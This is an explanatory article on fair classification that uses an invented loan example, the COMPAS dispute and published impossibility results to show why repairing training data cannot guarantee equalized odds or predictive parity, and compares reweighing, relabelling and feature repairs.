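# Why repairing training data cannot guarantee equalized odds or predictive parity, and how to choose a fairness method

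## What do equalized odds and predictive parity require of a classifier?

A classifier is a rule that uses the data available about a case to assign it to one of two or more classes. Lenders use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, and some American courts use risk scores similarly when deciding whom to hold before trial. Many of these rules come from machine learning, in which a program searches for a rule that would have predicted the known outcomes of past cases well. The predictions are never perfect, and even when overall accuracy is good, the mistakes can fall much more heavily on one group of people than on another. Fair classification is the field that measures such differences and tries to remove them. Researchers in educational testing were already working with similar fairness criteria in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness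 and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan.

Developers can make a classifier fairer at three stages. Data repair (pre-processing) changes the weights, labels or features of the data before a model learns from them. A training-time constraint (in-processing) builds the fairness criterion into the learning objective or the algorithm. A post-training adjustment (post-processing) changes the model's decisions or thresholds. In *Through the Data Management Lens*, Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2022) compared 13 methods from all three stages. They concluded that because data repair happens before there are any predictions, it can serve fewer notions of fairness and does not always come with a guarantee. They class equalized odds and predictive parity as "error-aware" criteria, which compare how often a classifier is right or wrong in each group. Whether the limit on data repair is real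 depends on what these two criteria require.

### Two hundred loan applicants

In an invented example, 200 people apply for a loan, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. A and B are protected groups, which are defined by an attribute such as sex or race. Fairness criteria compare the classifier's behaviour across these groups. Each applicant has a true label Y, which is 1 if the person would repay and 0 if the person would default. A group's base rate p is the share of its members with Y = 1, here 0.60 in A and 0.30 in B. The lender cannot see Y, but it sees each applicant's group and credit score, which is high, middle or low.

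| Credit score | A: repay | A: default | A: share repaying | B: repay | B: default | B: share repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 4 | 0.90 | 9 | 7 | 0.56 |
| Middle | 18 | 12 | 0.60 | 12 | 21 | 0.36 |
| Low | 6 | 24 | 0.20 | 9 | 42 | 0.18 |
| All | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | 30 | 70 | 0.30 |

The prediction, written Ŷ, is 1 when the classifier accepts an applicant and 0 when it rejects one. Accepting everyone with a given score in a given group produces one error per defaulter, and rejecting them all produces one error per repayer. The classifier therefore makes the fewest errors by accepting people whose chance of repayment is above 1/2, a rule that *Classification* states for features of any kind. A group-aware classifier, which may use the protected attribute when it decides, then accepts high and middle scores in A but only high scores in B, because the middle score covers 18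 repayers and 12 defaulters in A, and 12 repayers and 21 defaulters in B. This classifier is Bayes-optimal for the population, meaning that it has the lowest possible error given the score and the group. It still makes 50 errors in 200: in A it accepts 16 defaulters and rejects 6 repayers, and in B it accepts 7 defaulters and rejects 21 repayers.

Three rates describe those errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier accepts, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1). The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative people whom it accepts, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0). Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of accepted people who are truly positive, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1).

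| Most accurate group-aware classifier | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| FPR | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.77 | 0.56 |

A repayer from B is a third as likely to get a loan as a repayer from A. Yet loans to B default more often, with 7 defaults in 16 loans against 16 in 70 for A. Faulty training cannot explain these gaps, because the classifier works from the exact counts. They come partly from the base rates and partly from the score, which identifies repayers less well in B. Defaulters have the same spread of scores in both groups (10% high, 30% middle, 60% low), but 60% of A's repayers have a high score, compared with only 30% of B's.

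Hiding the group from the lender does not close the gaps. A group-blind classifier, which may not use the protected attribute, has to pool the two groups. In the pool, 45 of the 56 people with a high score would repay, but only 30 of the 63 with a middle score would, so the most accurate group-blind rule accepts only high scores. Its FPR is 0.10 in both groups, but its TPR is 0.60 in A and 0.30 in B, and its precision is 0.90 in A and 0.56 in B. Its errors also rise to 56. With richer data, the classifier may not be blind to the group at all, because many features that each correlate weakly with group membership can together reveal it.

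The cut-off of 1/2 treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which few lenders would. In its credit-scoring example, *Classification* makes a bad loan cost six times what a good one earns. A loan is then profitable only when the chance of repayment is above 6/7, about 0.86. In the invented population, only the high scorers in A reach that threshold, so nobody in B would get a loan. Equal costs keep the arithmetic simple, but the size of the gap between groups depends on the costs chosen.

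### Four criteria

Write G for the group. Demographic parity means equal acceptance rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The true label does not appear in it. The classifier above misses it widely, at 0.70 against 0.16.

Equalized odds means equal TPR and equal FPR:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

Equalized odds requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to, and that the same be true among people who would default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced the criterion under this name in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Formally, it requires prediction and group to be independent once the true label is fixed. Approval rates may still differ between groups, but only because repayment rates differ.

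Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which keeps the equation for y = 1 and drops the one for y = 0. TPR must match across groups, but FPR may differ. They used loans as an example, where people who would repay should have an equal chance of getting a loan, with no requirement about those who would default.

Predictive parity means equal precision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

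Under predictive parity, accepted applicants are equally likely to repay whichever group they come from. Equalized odds swaps the roles of label and prediction, so it compares how likely people who would repay are to get a loan in each group.

A perfect classifier, with Ŷ = Y for everyone, has TPR 1, FPR 0 and precision 1 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds, equal opportunity and predictive parity. It fails demographic parity because it accepts 60 people from A and 30 from B. Hardt and colleagues criticized demographic parity for excluding the perfect classifier in cases like this. They also objected that a lender can satisfy demographic parity by choosing carefully in one group and accepting the same percentage of the other group at random.

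All four criteria depend only on how many people fall into each combination of group, recorded label and prediction. With two groups and binary labels, anyone who has these eight counts can check every criterion without knowing how the classifier works. But the check assumes that the recorded labels are correct. *Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022) states this assumption explicitly in its work on equalized odds. If the labels reflect past injustice, equal error rates measured against them do little good.

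### Why the two criteria conflict

A short calculation ties precision to the other rates. In a group of n people, np are truly positive and the classifier accepts np·TPR of them. It also accepts n(1 − p)·FPR of the truly negative. Precision is the first number as a share of the two together, and n cancels:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

This gives 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.16) = 0.77 for A and 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.07) = 0.56 for B, as in the table.

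The base rate enters precision directly, and this is where the trouble starts. Suppose a new classifier treats A the way the old one treats B, so that both groups have TPR 0.30 and FPR 0.10 and equalized odds holds. In A it accepts 18 repayers and 4 defaulters, a precision of 0.82. In B precision is still 0.56. Other common values of TPR and FPR do not help, which is easiest to see in odds, the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting:

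precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

The factor p / (1 − p) is 1.5 in A and 3/7 in B, a ratio of 3.5. If TPR and FPR are equal across the groups, and neither is zero, the odds that an accepted applicant repays must be 3.5 times as high in A as in B. A better classifier that also equalizes these rates raises the odds in both groups but does not change their ratio.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published the relation in a form solved for the false positive rate:

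FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

If a classifier satisfies predictive parity, so that precision is equal across groups, but base rates differ, then the ratio of FPR to TPR must also differ. At least one of the two rates is therefore unequal, and equalized odds fails. Predictive parity is still algebraically compatible with equal opportunity, which requires only equal TPR, provided that FPR in group A is 3.5 times FPR in group B.

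*Classification* proves that the conflict arises for any binary classifier with a nonzero FPR, meaning one that accepts some truly negative people. The proof uses a slightly stronger criterion that also requires the share of truly negative people among the rejected to match across groups. If only precision has to match, there are two exceptions. A classifier that never accepts a defaulter has precision 1 in both groups, however many repayers it rejects, and one that accepts defaulters but no repayers has precision 0 in both. Neither is practical for a useful lender here, since even the high scorers include 4 defaulters in A and 7 in B.

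A similar theorem applies to scores that estimate a probability. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. The first is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 60% of the people in a group who score 0.6 are truly positive. The second is that truly positive people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for truly negative people.

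*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) gives a graphical proof. Let f be the average score of a group's truly negative members, and m the average amount by which the scores of its truly positive members fall short of 1. If the scores are calibrated for the group, their average equals the group's base rate p, so p = (1 − p)f + p(1 − m), which rearranges to m = f(1 − p)/p. Plotting m against f gives a straight line through the origin whose slope depends only on the base rate. Two groups with different base rates have different lines, which meet only at the origin, where the predictor makes no mistakes.

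The loan example shows this effect. If each applicant's score is the share repaying from the first table, the scores are calibrated by construction, but repayers average 0.74 in A and 0.37 in B, and defaulters average 0.39 in A and 0.27 in B. The scores also show that calibration differs from predictive parity, a point Chouldechova makes in general terms. Accepting everyone with a score above 1/2 reproduces the original classifier. Its precision is 0.77 in A and 0.56 in B because the accepted applicants in A have scores of either 0.90 or 0.60, while those in B all have a score of 0.56.

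Demographic parity is also hard to combine with the other criteria. A group's acceptance rate is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, where p is its base rate, so under equalized odds the two groups' acceptance rates differ by the gap in base rates times (TPR − FPR). If the base rates differ, this is zero only for a useless classifier that accepts repayers and defaulters equally often. As Tang and Zhang summarize, any two of demographic parity, equalized odds and parity of predictive values conflict. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) covers every finite checklist of criteria, not just fixed combinations, and recovers the earlier results as the checklist grows.

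These proofs do not depend on how the classifier was built, and Kleinberg and colleagues stress that theirs applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms. It would be unfair to fault data repair for failing to deliver equalized odds and predictive parity together when base rates differ, because constraints during training and adjustments afterwards cannot do so either. A fair criticism would have to be that data repair fails to deliver one of them alone, which these theorems do not cover.

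The conflict remains even if the criteria need only hold approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if all three of their conditions nearly hold, then prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Compromises are still possible. Benger and Ligett (2025), in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, measured how far a predictor departs from equalized odds and how far from calibration within groups. When group membership adds no information about the label beyond what the features already contain, the best attainable pairs of these two measures form a convex curve, so accepting slightly worse calibration may allow a fairly large reduction in the gap between the groups' error rates. They also found an exception to the conflict for labels with more than two values, which doesn't extend to yes-or-no labels such as repayment. Suppose the label is a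 string of three binary digits, each of which is 1 with probability 1/2 in one group and 1/4 in the other, and the predictor reports only the number of ones. Equalized odds and calibration within groups then both hold exactly, although the predictor often cannot identify the string.

The remaining premise is that base rates differ between groups and are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) instead treats them as the result of people's choices to comply or not, which depend on how burdensome compliance is and how much the classifier's decision is worth to them. A designer can then equalize error rates and set the rewards attached to the decisions so that base rates are equal too, and predictive parity follows from the identity above. But if compliance is systematically more burdensome for one group, the designer has to attach a larger reward to the decision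 for that group. A lender would be offering better terms to some applicants because of their group, and many people would call that unfair in itself.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over these criteria concerned COMPAS, Northpointe's tool for scoring criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. "Positive" here means the bad outcome, so a false positive is a person rated higher-risk who does not reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years and counted every score above "low" as higher-risk. Among those who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher-risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants low-risk. Northpointe replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity, and ProPublica's own tables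 roughly support this, with a precision of 0.63 for black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants. Northpointe also argued that the test serves its customers, mainly judges, well. ProPublica's journalists replied that the test looks very different to defendants wrongly classified as future criminals.

Both sides' numbers were correct. Chouldechova put the recidivism rates in the data at 51% for black and 39% for white defendants. With rates this different, any cut-off at which COMPAS satisfies predictive parity must leave some imbalance in the error rates. On ProPublica's counts, equal precision and equal TPR would still have left the FPR of black defendants about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because the tool also flagged a larger share of black reoffenders than of white ones. Northpointe could have moved the cut-offs to reduce one kind of gap at the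 expense of another, but the theorem rules out eliminating all of them.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in the cutoff for screening dates had left too many recidivists in the data set, so the two-year recidivism rate was 45.1% when it should have been 36.2%. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. This is what the identity would suggest, since TPR and FPR are each calculated among people with the same true label, while precision combines people with both labels. With ProPublica's overall TPR of 0.63 and FPR of 0.32, lowering the base rate from 45.1% to 36.2% reduces precision from 0.61 to 0.52.

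## What does a repair to the training data change, and what does it promise?

A training set is a table with one row per person, holding features, a group and a label. The crudest repair deletes the group column, which holds the protected attribute. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) tried this on the Census Income data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. When a decision tree could use sex, it predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 16.5 percentage points. Without the sex column, the gap was 16.7 points. One of the remaining columns records whether the person is a husband or a wife, which reveals the sex of married people.

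### Reweighing and relabelling

Reweighing leaves every row as it is and attaches a weight to it. For a person in group a with label y, the weight is

w(a, y) = P(a) P(y) / P(a, y)

The numerator is the share of the data that this combination would make up if group and label were independent, and the denominator is its actual share. In the loan example, half of the applicants belong to A and 45% of all applicants repay, so under independence A's repayers would make up 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 of the data. They actually make up 0.30, so their weight is 0.225 / 0.30 = 0.75.

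| | People | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repay | 60 | 0.75 | 45 |
| A, default | 40 | 1.375 | 55 |
| B, repay | 30 | 1.5 | 45 |
| B, default | 70 | 0.786 | 55 |

In each group, the weights now add up to 45 for repayers and 55 for defaulters. A learner that minimizes weighted error counts a mistake about a repayer from B twice as much as one about a repayer from A.

Some learning algorithms cannot use weights. For these, Kamiran and Calders resample the rows until the actual counts match the weighted ones. Here, that means dropping 15 repayers from A and 15 defaulters from B, and duplicating 15 defaulters from A and 15 repayers from B. They can choose the rows at random or use a variant called preferential sampling, which picks people close to the decision boundary on the theory that discrimination most likely affected borderline cases.

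Massaging changes the labels. It first trains a ranker on the original data to estimate each person's chance of a positive label. It then switches the highest-ranked negative labels in the disadvantaged group to positive, and the same number of the lowest-ranked positive labels in the other group to negative. The number of labels to switch in each group is the gap in base rates times the product of the two group sizes, divided by the total number of people, which here is 0.30 × 100 × 100 / 200 = 15. In B, the 7 defaulters with high scores and 8 of the 21 with middle scores are relabeled as repayers. In A, the 6 repayers with low scores and 9 of the 18 with middle scores are relabeled as defaulters. Each group ends up with 45 positive labels.

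Thirty of the 200 labels are now false. A theorem by Kamiran and Calders implies that even a lender who could predict repayment perfectly would have to make at least 30 mistakes to equalize acceptance rates while still granting 90 loans. But they often had in mind labels that are themselves suspect. In one of their scenarios, an employment bureau records a match as successful if the company hired the candidate, and companies have long favoured white men for senior posts. Relabelling might make such records more accurate, but it cannot do so in the loan example, where the labels record who actually repaid.

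Neither reweighing nor massaging changes the data of new applicants. Kamiran and Calders wanted to use group membership only during learning, and they tested their classifiers on unmodified data.

### Repairing the features

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) repaired the numerical features one at a time without changing the labels. Their quantile repair finds a person's rank within their own group, looks up the value at that rank in every group, and replaces the person's value with the median of those values. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. In an invented example from the paper, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both receive 625.

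We can repair the credit score in the loan example by counting high as 2, middle as 1 and low as 0, then ranking the people in each group by score, with ties broken at random. The top 16 people in each group have high scores and keep their 2. The next 24 have high scores in A but middle scores in B, so they all get the average, 1.5. Of the rest in each group, 9 people get 1, 21 get 0.5 and 30 get 0. The repaired score has the same distribution in both groups, so any rule that uses only this score must accept the same share of each. Applicants in each group stay in the same order, except that some who were tied now have different scores.

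Feldman and colleagues aimed to satisfy the "80 percent rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a selection process is suspect if it accepts one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. This is demographic parity with some slack. They linked the rule to how well the features predict a person's group. Suppose a lender accepts only people with high original scores, who make up 40% of A and 16% of B. Someone who guesses that accepted people belong to A and rejected people to B will be wrong about 60% of A and 16% of B, an average error of 0.38, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip. Any classifier that breaks the rule while accepting a share β of the disadvantaged group can be used in this way to guess the group with an average error of at most 1/2 − β/8. If nobody can guess the group that well from the features, no classifier that uses only those features can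 break the rule at that acceptance rate. An auditor can therefore clear a data set without seeing the lender's algorithm.

Repairing each feature separately can leave information about the group in combinations of features. Income and savings, for example, could each have the same distribution in both groups but rise together in one group and move in opposite directions in the other. The pair would then reveal the group, even though neither feature does alone. New applicants' features must also go through the same repair, because the classifier learned its cut-offs on the repaired scale. That requires knowing each new applicant's group, even if the classifier is never given it.

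A partial repair moves each value only part of the way to the median and reduces accuracy less than a full repair does. How much a full repair reduces accuracy depends heavily on the data. Feldman and colleagues measured usefulness as 1 minus the average of the error rates for positive and negative labels. With a full repair, it fell from about 74% to 72% on the census data. On a German data set of 1,000 credit records, with age as the protected attribute, it fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing.

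Calmon, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention*, change features and labels together. They search for a randomized rule that takes a person's group, features X and label Y and returns repaired versions X′ and Y′. The best rule keeps the joint distribution of features and labels as close as possible to the original, subject to two constraints. The first limits how far each group's repaired labels may stray from a common target distribution T:

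|P(Y′ = y | G = g) / T(y) − 1| ≤ ε

An alternative version compares the groups directly with each other. The second constraint limits the expected change to each individual's record. Without it, the rule could replace everyone's record with a random draw from the whole population. This would satisfy the first constraint perfectly and preserve the overall distribution, but each person's new record would have no connection to their original one.

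Calmon and colleagues applied the method to about 5,000 of ProPublica's recidivism records. It lowered the recorded reoffending rate from 59.3% to 40.4% for African-American men and from 43.0% to 40.4% for white men, and left the rates for women unchanged. Among young African-American men who had reoffended, the most common change was to record that they had not. The second most common was to move them from the under-25 age category to the 25-to-45 category.

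A new person has no label yet, so at decision time a second randomized rule repairs their features using only their group and original features. *Repairing without Retraining* (2019) points out that this randomness could let a rejected loan applicant keep reapplying until the outcome changed.

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replaced the features altogether with a representation, a transformed version that stands in for the originals in training and in use. Their method places a number of prototypes, which are points in the space of features, and assigns each person to every prototype with a probability that falls with distance. Training minimizes a weighted sum of three losses:

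L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y

L_z is the sum, over all prototypes, of the difference between the two groups' average probabilities of being assigned to each prototype. L_x measures how badly the prototypes reconstruct the original features, and L_y how badly they predict the labels. The weights A_z, A_x and A_y set how much each term counts. New applicants' data goes through the same mapping before it reaches the classifier.

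If L_z reaches zero, a prototype drawn with these probabilities carries no information about the group. Zemel and colleagues show that the average predicted score is then equal across groups, because each person's score is an average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by that person's probabilities. But equal average scores do not guarantee equal acceptance rates at a given cut-off. If everyone in one group scores 0.55, and half of the other group scores 0.9 and half 0.2, both groups average 0.55. A cut-off of 0.5 would then accept all of the first group and only half of the second.

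### From repaired data to fair decisions

| Repair | What it changes | Condition on the repaired data | New applicants' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Weights | Label independent of group | Unchanged |
| Massaging | Labels | Label independent of group | Unchanged |
| Quantile repair | Numerical features | Each feature independent of group | Repaired |
| Optimized perturbation | Features and labels | Label nearly independent of group | Features repaired |
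| Learned representation | All features | Prototype nearly independent of group | Mapped to prototypes |

None of these conditions involves predictions, so each repair needs a further assumption to affect decisions in a predictable way. If predictions follow the repaired labels, equal shares of positive labels lead to equal shares of acceptances. If the classifier uses only the repaired features, two groups with the same distribution of inputs get the same distribution of decisions. Either way, the result is equal acceptance rates, which is demographic parity. Equalized odds and predictive parity also depend on which people the classifier accepts. Calmon and colleagues explicitly set them aside, calling balanced error rates and predictive bias "less relevant criteria" for work on pre-processing.

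The assumption about features is close to a mathematical certainty when the repair covers the features jointly and is also applied to new data. The assumption about labels is much weaker. Kamiran and Calders claim only that a classifier trained on cleaned data is "likely" to discriminate less. The assumption can fail with reweighing because the weights exist only in training. A classifier that predicted repayment perfectly would fit the reweighed data perfectly and still accept 60 people from A and 30 from B. Massaging does better on this point, because a classifier that reproduced the new labels would accept 45 of the original applicants from each group.

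In *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017) found no theoretical guarantee for what they call the "fundamental assumption" of data repair. They measured discrimination as the difference in acceptance rates and proved that it can persist in the predictions even after a repair has removed it completely from the training data, because the classifier's own errors can bring it back. They also concluded that a repair can guarantee fair predictions only if it changes nothing but the labels. In their setting new applicants' data is not repaired, so a method that also shifts the features trains the classifier on a different population from the one it will be used on. Reweighing shifts the features indirectly. In the weighted data, the share of high scorers falls from 40% to 32.5% in A and rises from 16% to 19% in B. A rule that accepts high scorers therefore shows a smaller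 gap in acceptance rates in training than in use.

Calmon and colleagues give a guarantee, but it requires the model to reproduce the probabilities of the repaired labels given the repaired features and the group. If the model is not allowed to use the group, the repaired label must also be independent of the group given the repaired features, and adding that requirement makes the optimization much harder.

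The repairs often work well for demographic parity in practice, but the result depends on the learner. On the census data, preferential sampling reduced the gap between men and women from 17.9 points to 0.1 for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar people in the training data. For a decision tree, it reduced the gap from 16.5 points to 3.3, while accuracy fell from 86.1% to 84.3%. Kamiran and Calders also massaged the data and varied how many neighbours the nearest-neighbour classifier used. With more neighbours it became more accurate, but more of the gap remained, presumably because averaging over many people makes it less sensitive to a few changed labels. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) still list persistent disparity as the drawback of data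 repair, though they also design a resampling method for other criteria, including equal opportunity.

### Causal repairs

Some repairs aim to remove only the part of a gap that has an unacceptable cause. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016) uses a loan model in which race can affect the decision directly, through the applicant's zip code, or through income. It treats the first two paths as discrimination and the third as explainable, and removes the discriminatory effects from the data. *Capuchin* (Salimi and colleagues, 2019) targets "justifiable fairness", which lets the group influence the decision only through attributes that someone has declared admissible. The system inserts and deletes rows until the label is independent of the inadmissible attributes among people with the same admissible ones. *Data Management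 for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) describes this condition as sufficient for a justifiably fair classifier. Islam and colleagues note that this repair also relies on predictions following the repaired labels. Neither causal notion compares error rates or precision between groups.

### Why people choose data repair

The main attraction of repairing the training data is that it works with any model. Kamiran and Calders compared their repairs with two methods that modify the learning algorithm. One worked only for decision trees and the other only for naive Bayes classifiers, a simple kind of probabilistic model. A lender that repairs the data can keep its existing software and switch to a better learning algorithm later.

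Repair is also attractive because whoever holds the data can do it. Calmon and colleagues suggest making it part of publishing data. Zemel and colleagues imagine an impartial party that constructs the representation and a vendor that may use only that representation. The vendor can then pursue its own objectives without anyone supervising its training. The same representation could serve several prediction tasks, an aim that *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) took further.

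This division of labour is simplest when the repair affects only the training data. A public agency could release reweighed loan records once and do nothing more. If it instead released records with quantile-repaired scores, every lender using them would need the agency's conversion tables and each new applicant's group for as long as the model stayed in use.

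## Why do error rates and precision escape a repair made before learning?

Suppose a public agency releases reweighed loan records and two lenders download them. The agency controls everything in the file, but it does not choose the lenders' software, and it finished its work before either lender made a prediction. The case against using data repair for equalized odds or predictive parity starts from this order of events:

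1. Whether a classifier satisfies equalized odds or predictive parity depends only on the joint distribution of group, true label and prediction.
2. A repair made before learning sets the features, groups, labels and weights in the training data. It does not set any predictions.
3. The predictions come from the learner, the algorithm that turns training data into a classifier, and different learners can produce different predictions from the same data.
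4. So the repair does not, in general, determine whether the classifier satisfies either criterion.

Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it has the property in step 1. In the loan example, the groups and true labels determine how many repayers and defaulters each group contains, but not how many of each the classifier accepts. The numbers of accepted repayers and accepted defaulters in the two groups make four numbers, which are enough to calculate TPR, FPR and precision in both groups. Kamiran and Calders use the same four numbers in a proof about accuracy, and note that every possible combination of them corresponds to some classifier. A lender that sees only three credit scores has fewer combinations to choose from, but still more than one.

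Kamiran and Calders define discrimination both for the labels in a data set and for a classifier's predictions. Each definition takes the difference between the groups' shares of positives, so a repair can bring the difference in the labels to zero in the hope that the difference in the predictions will follow. Equalized odds and predictive parity have no useful counterpart for labels. If the labels take the place of the predictions, the true positive rate becomes the share of positive people who are positive, which is always 1. The false positive rate is always 0, and precision is always 1. Every data set therefore meets both criteria, however unequal its groups, and there is nothing for a repair of the labels to correct.

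### Two lenders with the same repaired data

Both lenders start from the loan counts multiplied by the reweighing weights:

| Credit score | A: repay | A: default | B: repay | B: default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 27 | 5.5 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| Middle | 13.5 | 16.5 | 18 | 16.5 |
| Low | 4.5 | 33 | 13.5 | 33 |

Each lender's learner finds the rule with the smallest weighted error. The first lender's learner is group-aware. In A, repayers outweigh defaulters only among high scorers, so its rule accepts only high scorers there. In B, repayers also outweigh defaulters among middle scorers, by 18 to 16.5, so the rule accepts both high and middle scorers. The second lender's learner is group-blind, so it adds the two groups' weights together. Among middle scorers, repayers then total 31.5 and defaulters 33, so its rule accepts only high scorers in both groups.

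Applicants do not carry weights, so the fair test is how each rule treats the original 200 people, judged by whether they really would repay:

| | Group-aware: A | Group-aware: B | Group-blind: A | Group-blind: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| FPR | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

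Neither lender achieves equalized odds or predictive parity. The group-aware lender is four times as likely to give a loan to a defaulter from B as to a defaulter from A. The group-blind lender gives defaulters from both groups the same chance of a loan, but it is half as likely to lend to a repayer from B as to a repayer from A. The repair changes none of the group-blind lender's decisions, even though Kamiran and Calders designed reweighing for classifiers that do not use the group when they decide.

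Demographic parity also fails. The two groups' acceptance rates are 0.40 and 0.49 at one lender and 0.40 and 0.16 at the other, even though label and group are independent in the file both lenders used.

The group-blind result would also change if the second lender weighed its errors slightly differently. If it counted rejecting someone who would repay as 5% worse than making a bad loan, it would accept its middle scorers instead of rejecting them. FPR would then be 0.40 in both groups, and TPR would be 0.90 in A and 0.70 in B. The agency can't know how its users weigh these errors or what software they use.

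Weighting the data also distorts measured precision. Everyone with the same group and label gets the same weight, so each group's TPR and FPR are the same with or without the weights. Precision changes because it combines repayers and defaulters, whose weights differ. In the weighted file, the group-aware lender's precision is 0.83 in A and 0.59 in B, which makes the gap look about half its real size. Even a classifier with equal TPR and equal FPR across groups would have equal precision only in the weighted file, where both base rates are 0.45. Its precision would be unequal among real applicants, where the base rates are 0.60 and 0.30.

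### What "cannot be easily handled" could mean

Islam and colleagues first write that data repair "cannot enforce" criteria that balance the correctness of predictions across groups, because nothing about that correctness can be assumed before training. They then conclude, more cautiously, that equalized odds and predictive parity "cannot be easily handled in the pre-processing stage". None of the five repairs they compared was designed for either criterion, so their claim rests on argument rather than on failed attempts.

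The argument shows only that a repair cannot guarantee equalized odds or predictive parity. It does not show that a repair cannot bring a classifier closer to them, or that no classifier trained on repaired data can satisfy them. The two lenders are enough to rule out a guarantee for reweighing, since it would have to hold for both. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) likewise says that data repairs "do not guarantee" the removal of such disparities.

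A guarantee requires some assumption about the learner, and Calmon and colleagues had to make one even for acceptance rates. In *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, Sohn, Lin and Song (2026) study the agency's situation, in which a data manager repairs a data set and passes it on to users who train models of their own choosing. They knew of no earlier repair designed for a prediction task that came with a guarantee for such users. For example, weights tuned to make one neural network fairer may not make another kind of model any fairer.

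In their own method, the manager trains a model alongside the repair, from a family of models broad enough to include whatever the users might pick. They prove that a user's model will be no more unfair than it would have been on the original data if the manager's model has become fairer by a large enough margin. That margin depends on several things, including how badly both models fit the repaired labels and how far the repair moved the data. The proof also assumes that a small change in the features never causes a large jump in the prediction, which decision trees may violate. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is of improvement, not equality. It also doesn't cover error rates, because the proof measures unfairness as any dependence between prediction and group, which is the concern of demographic parity.

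Repair can still improve some fairness measures, as it does in the loan example. Reweighing brings the group-aware lender closer to equal opportunity by changing the TPR gap from 0.60 in A's favour (0.90 against 0.30) to 0.10 in B's favour. The FPR gap stays at 0.30 but changes direction, and predictive parity worsens as the precision gap grows from 0.21 to 0.47.

Real data show a similar mixture. Cavus and Yardimci (2026), in *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?*, applied a reweighting of this kind to five data sets and trained three learners on each. They divided the disadvantaged group's TPR by the other group's, so that 1 means equal opportunity, and treated anything from 0.80 to 1.25 as acceptable. These are the ratios before and after reweighting on three of the data sets:

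| Data set and groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit, by sex | 0.727 → 0.906 | 0.767 → 0.745 | 0.842 → 0.940 |
| Home-equity credit, by length of credit history | 1.331 → 1.000 | 1.221 → 1.004 | 1.247 → 0.931 |
| Census income, by sex | 0.925 → 1.307 | 0.912 → 1.249 | 0.924 → 1.262 |

On the home-equity data, reweighting brought logistic regression to equal opportunity to three decimal places. On the Taiwan data, it helped two learners and made the random forest slightly worse, though a change of 0.02 on one test set could easily be noise. The census results are less likely to be noise. All three learners started with women's TPR slightly below men's, and reweighting overshot equal opportunity, leaving women's TPR about 25% to 31% above men's. It still fell short of demographic parity, with women receiving positive predictions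 at only 56% to 63% of men's rate.

Weights chosen with error rates in mind can do better. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) weights the data so that positive and negative labels count equally within every group, and reports significant improvements in equalized odds across eight data sets.

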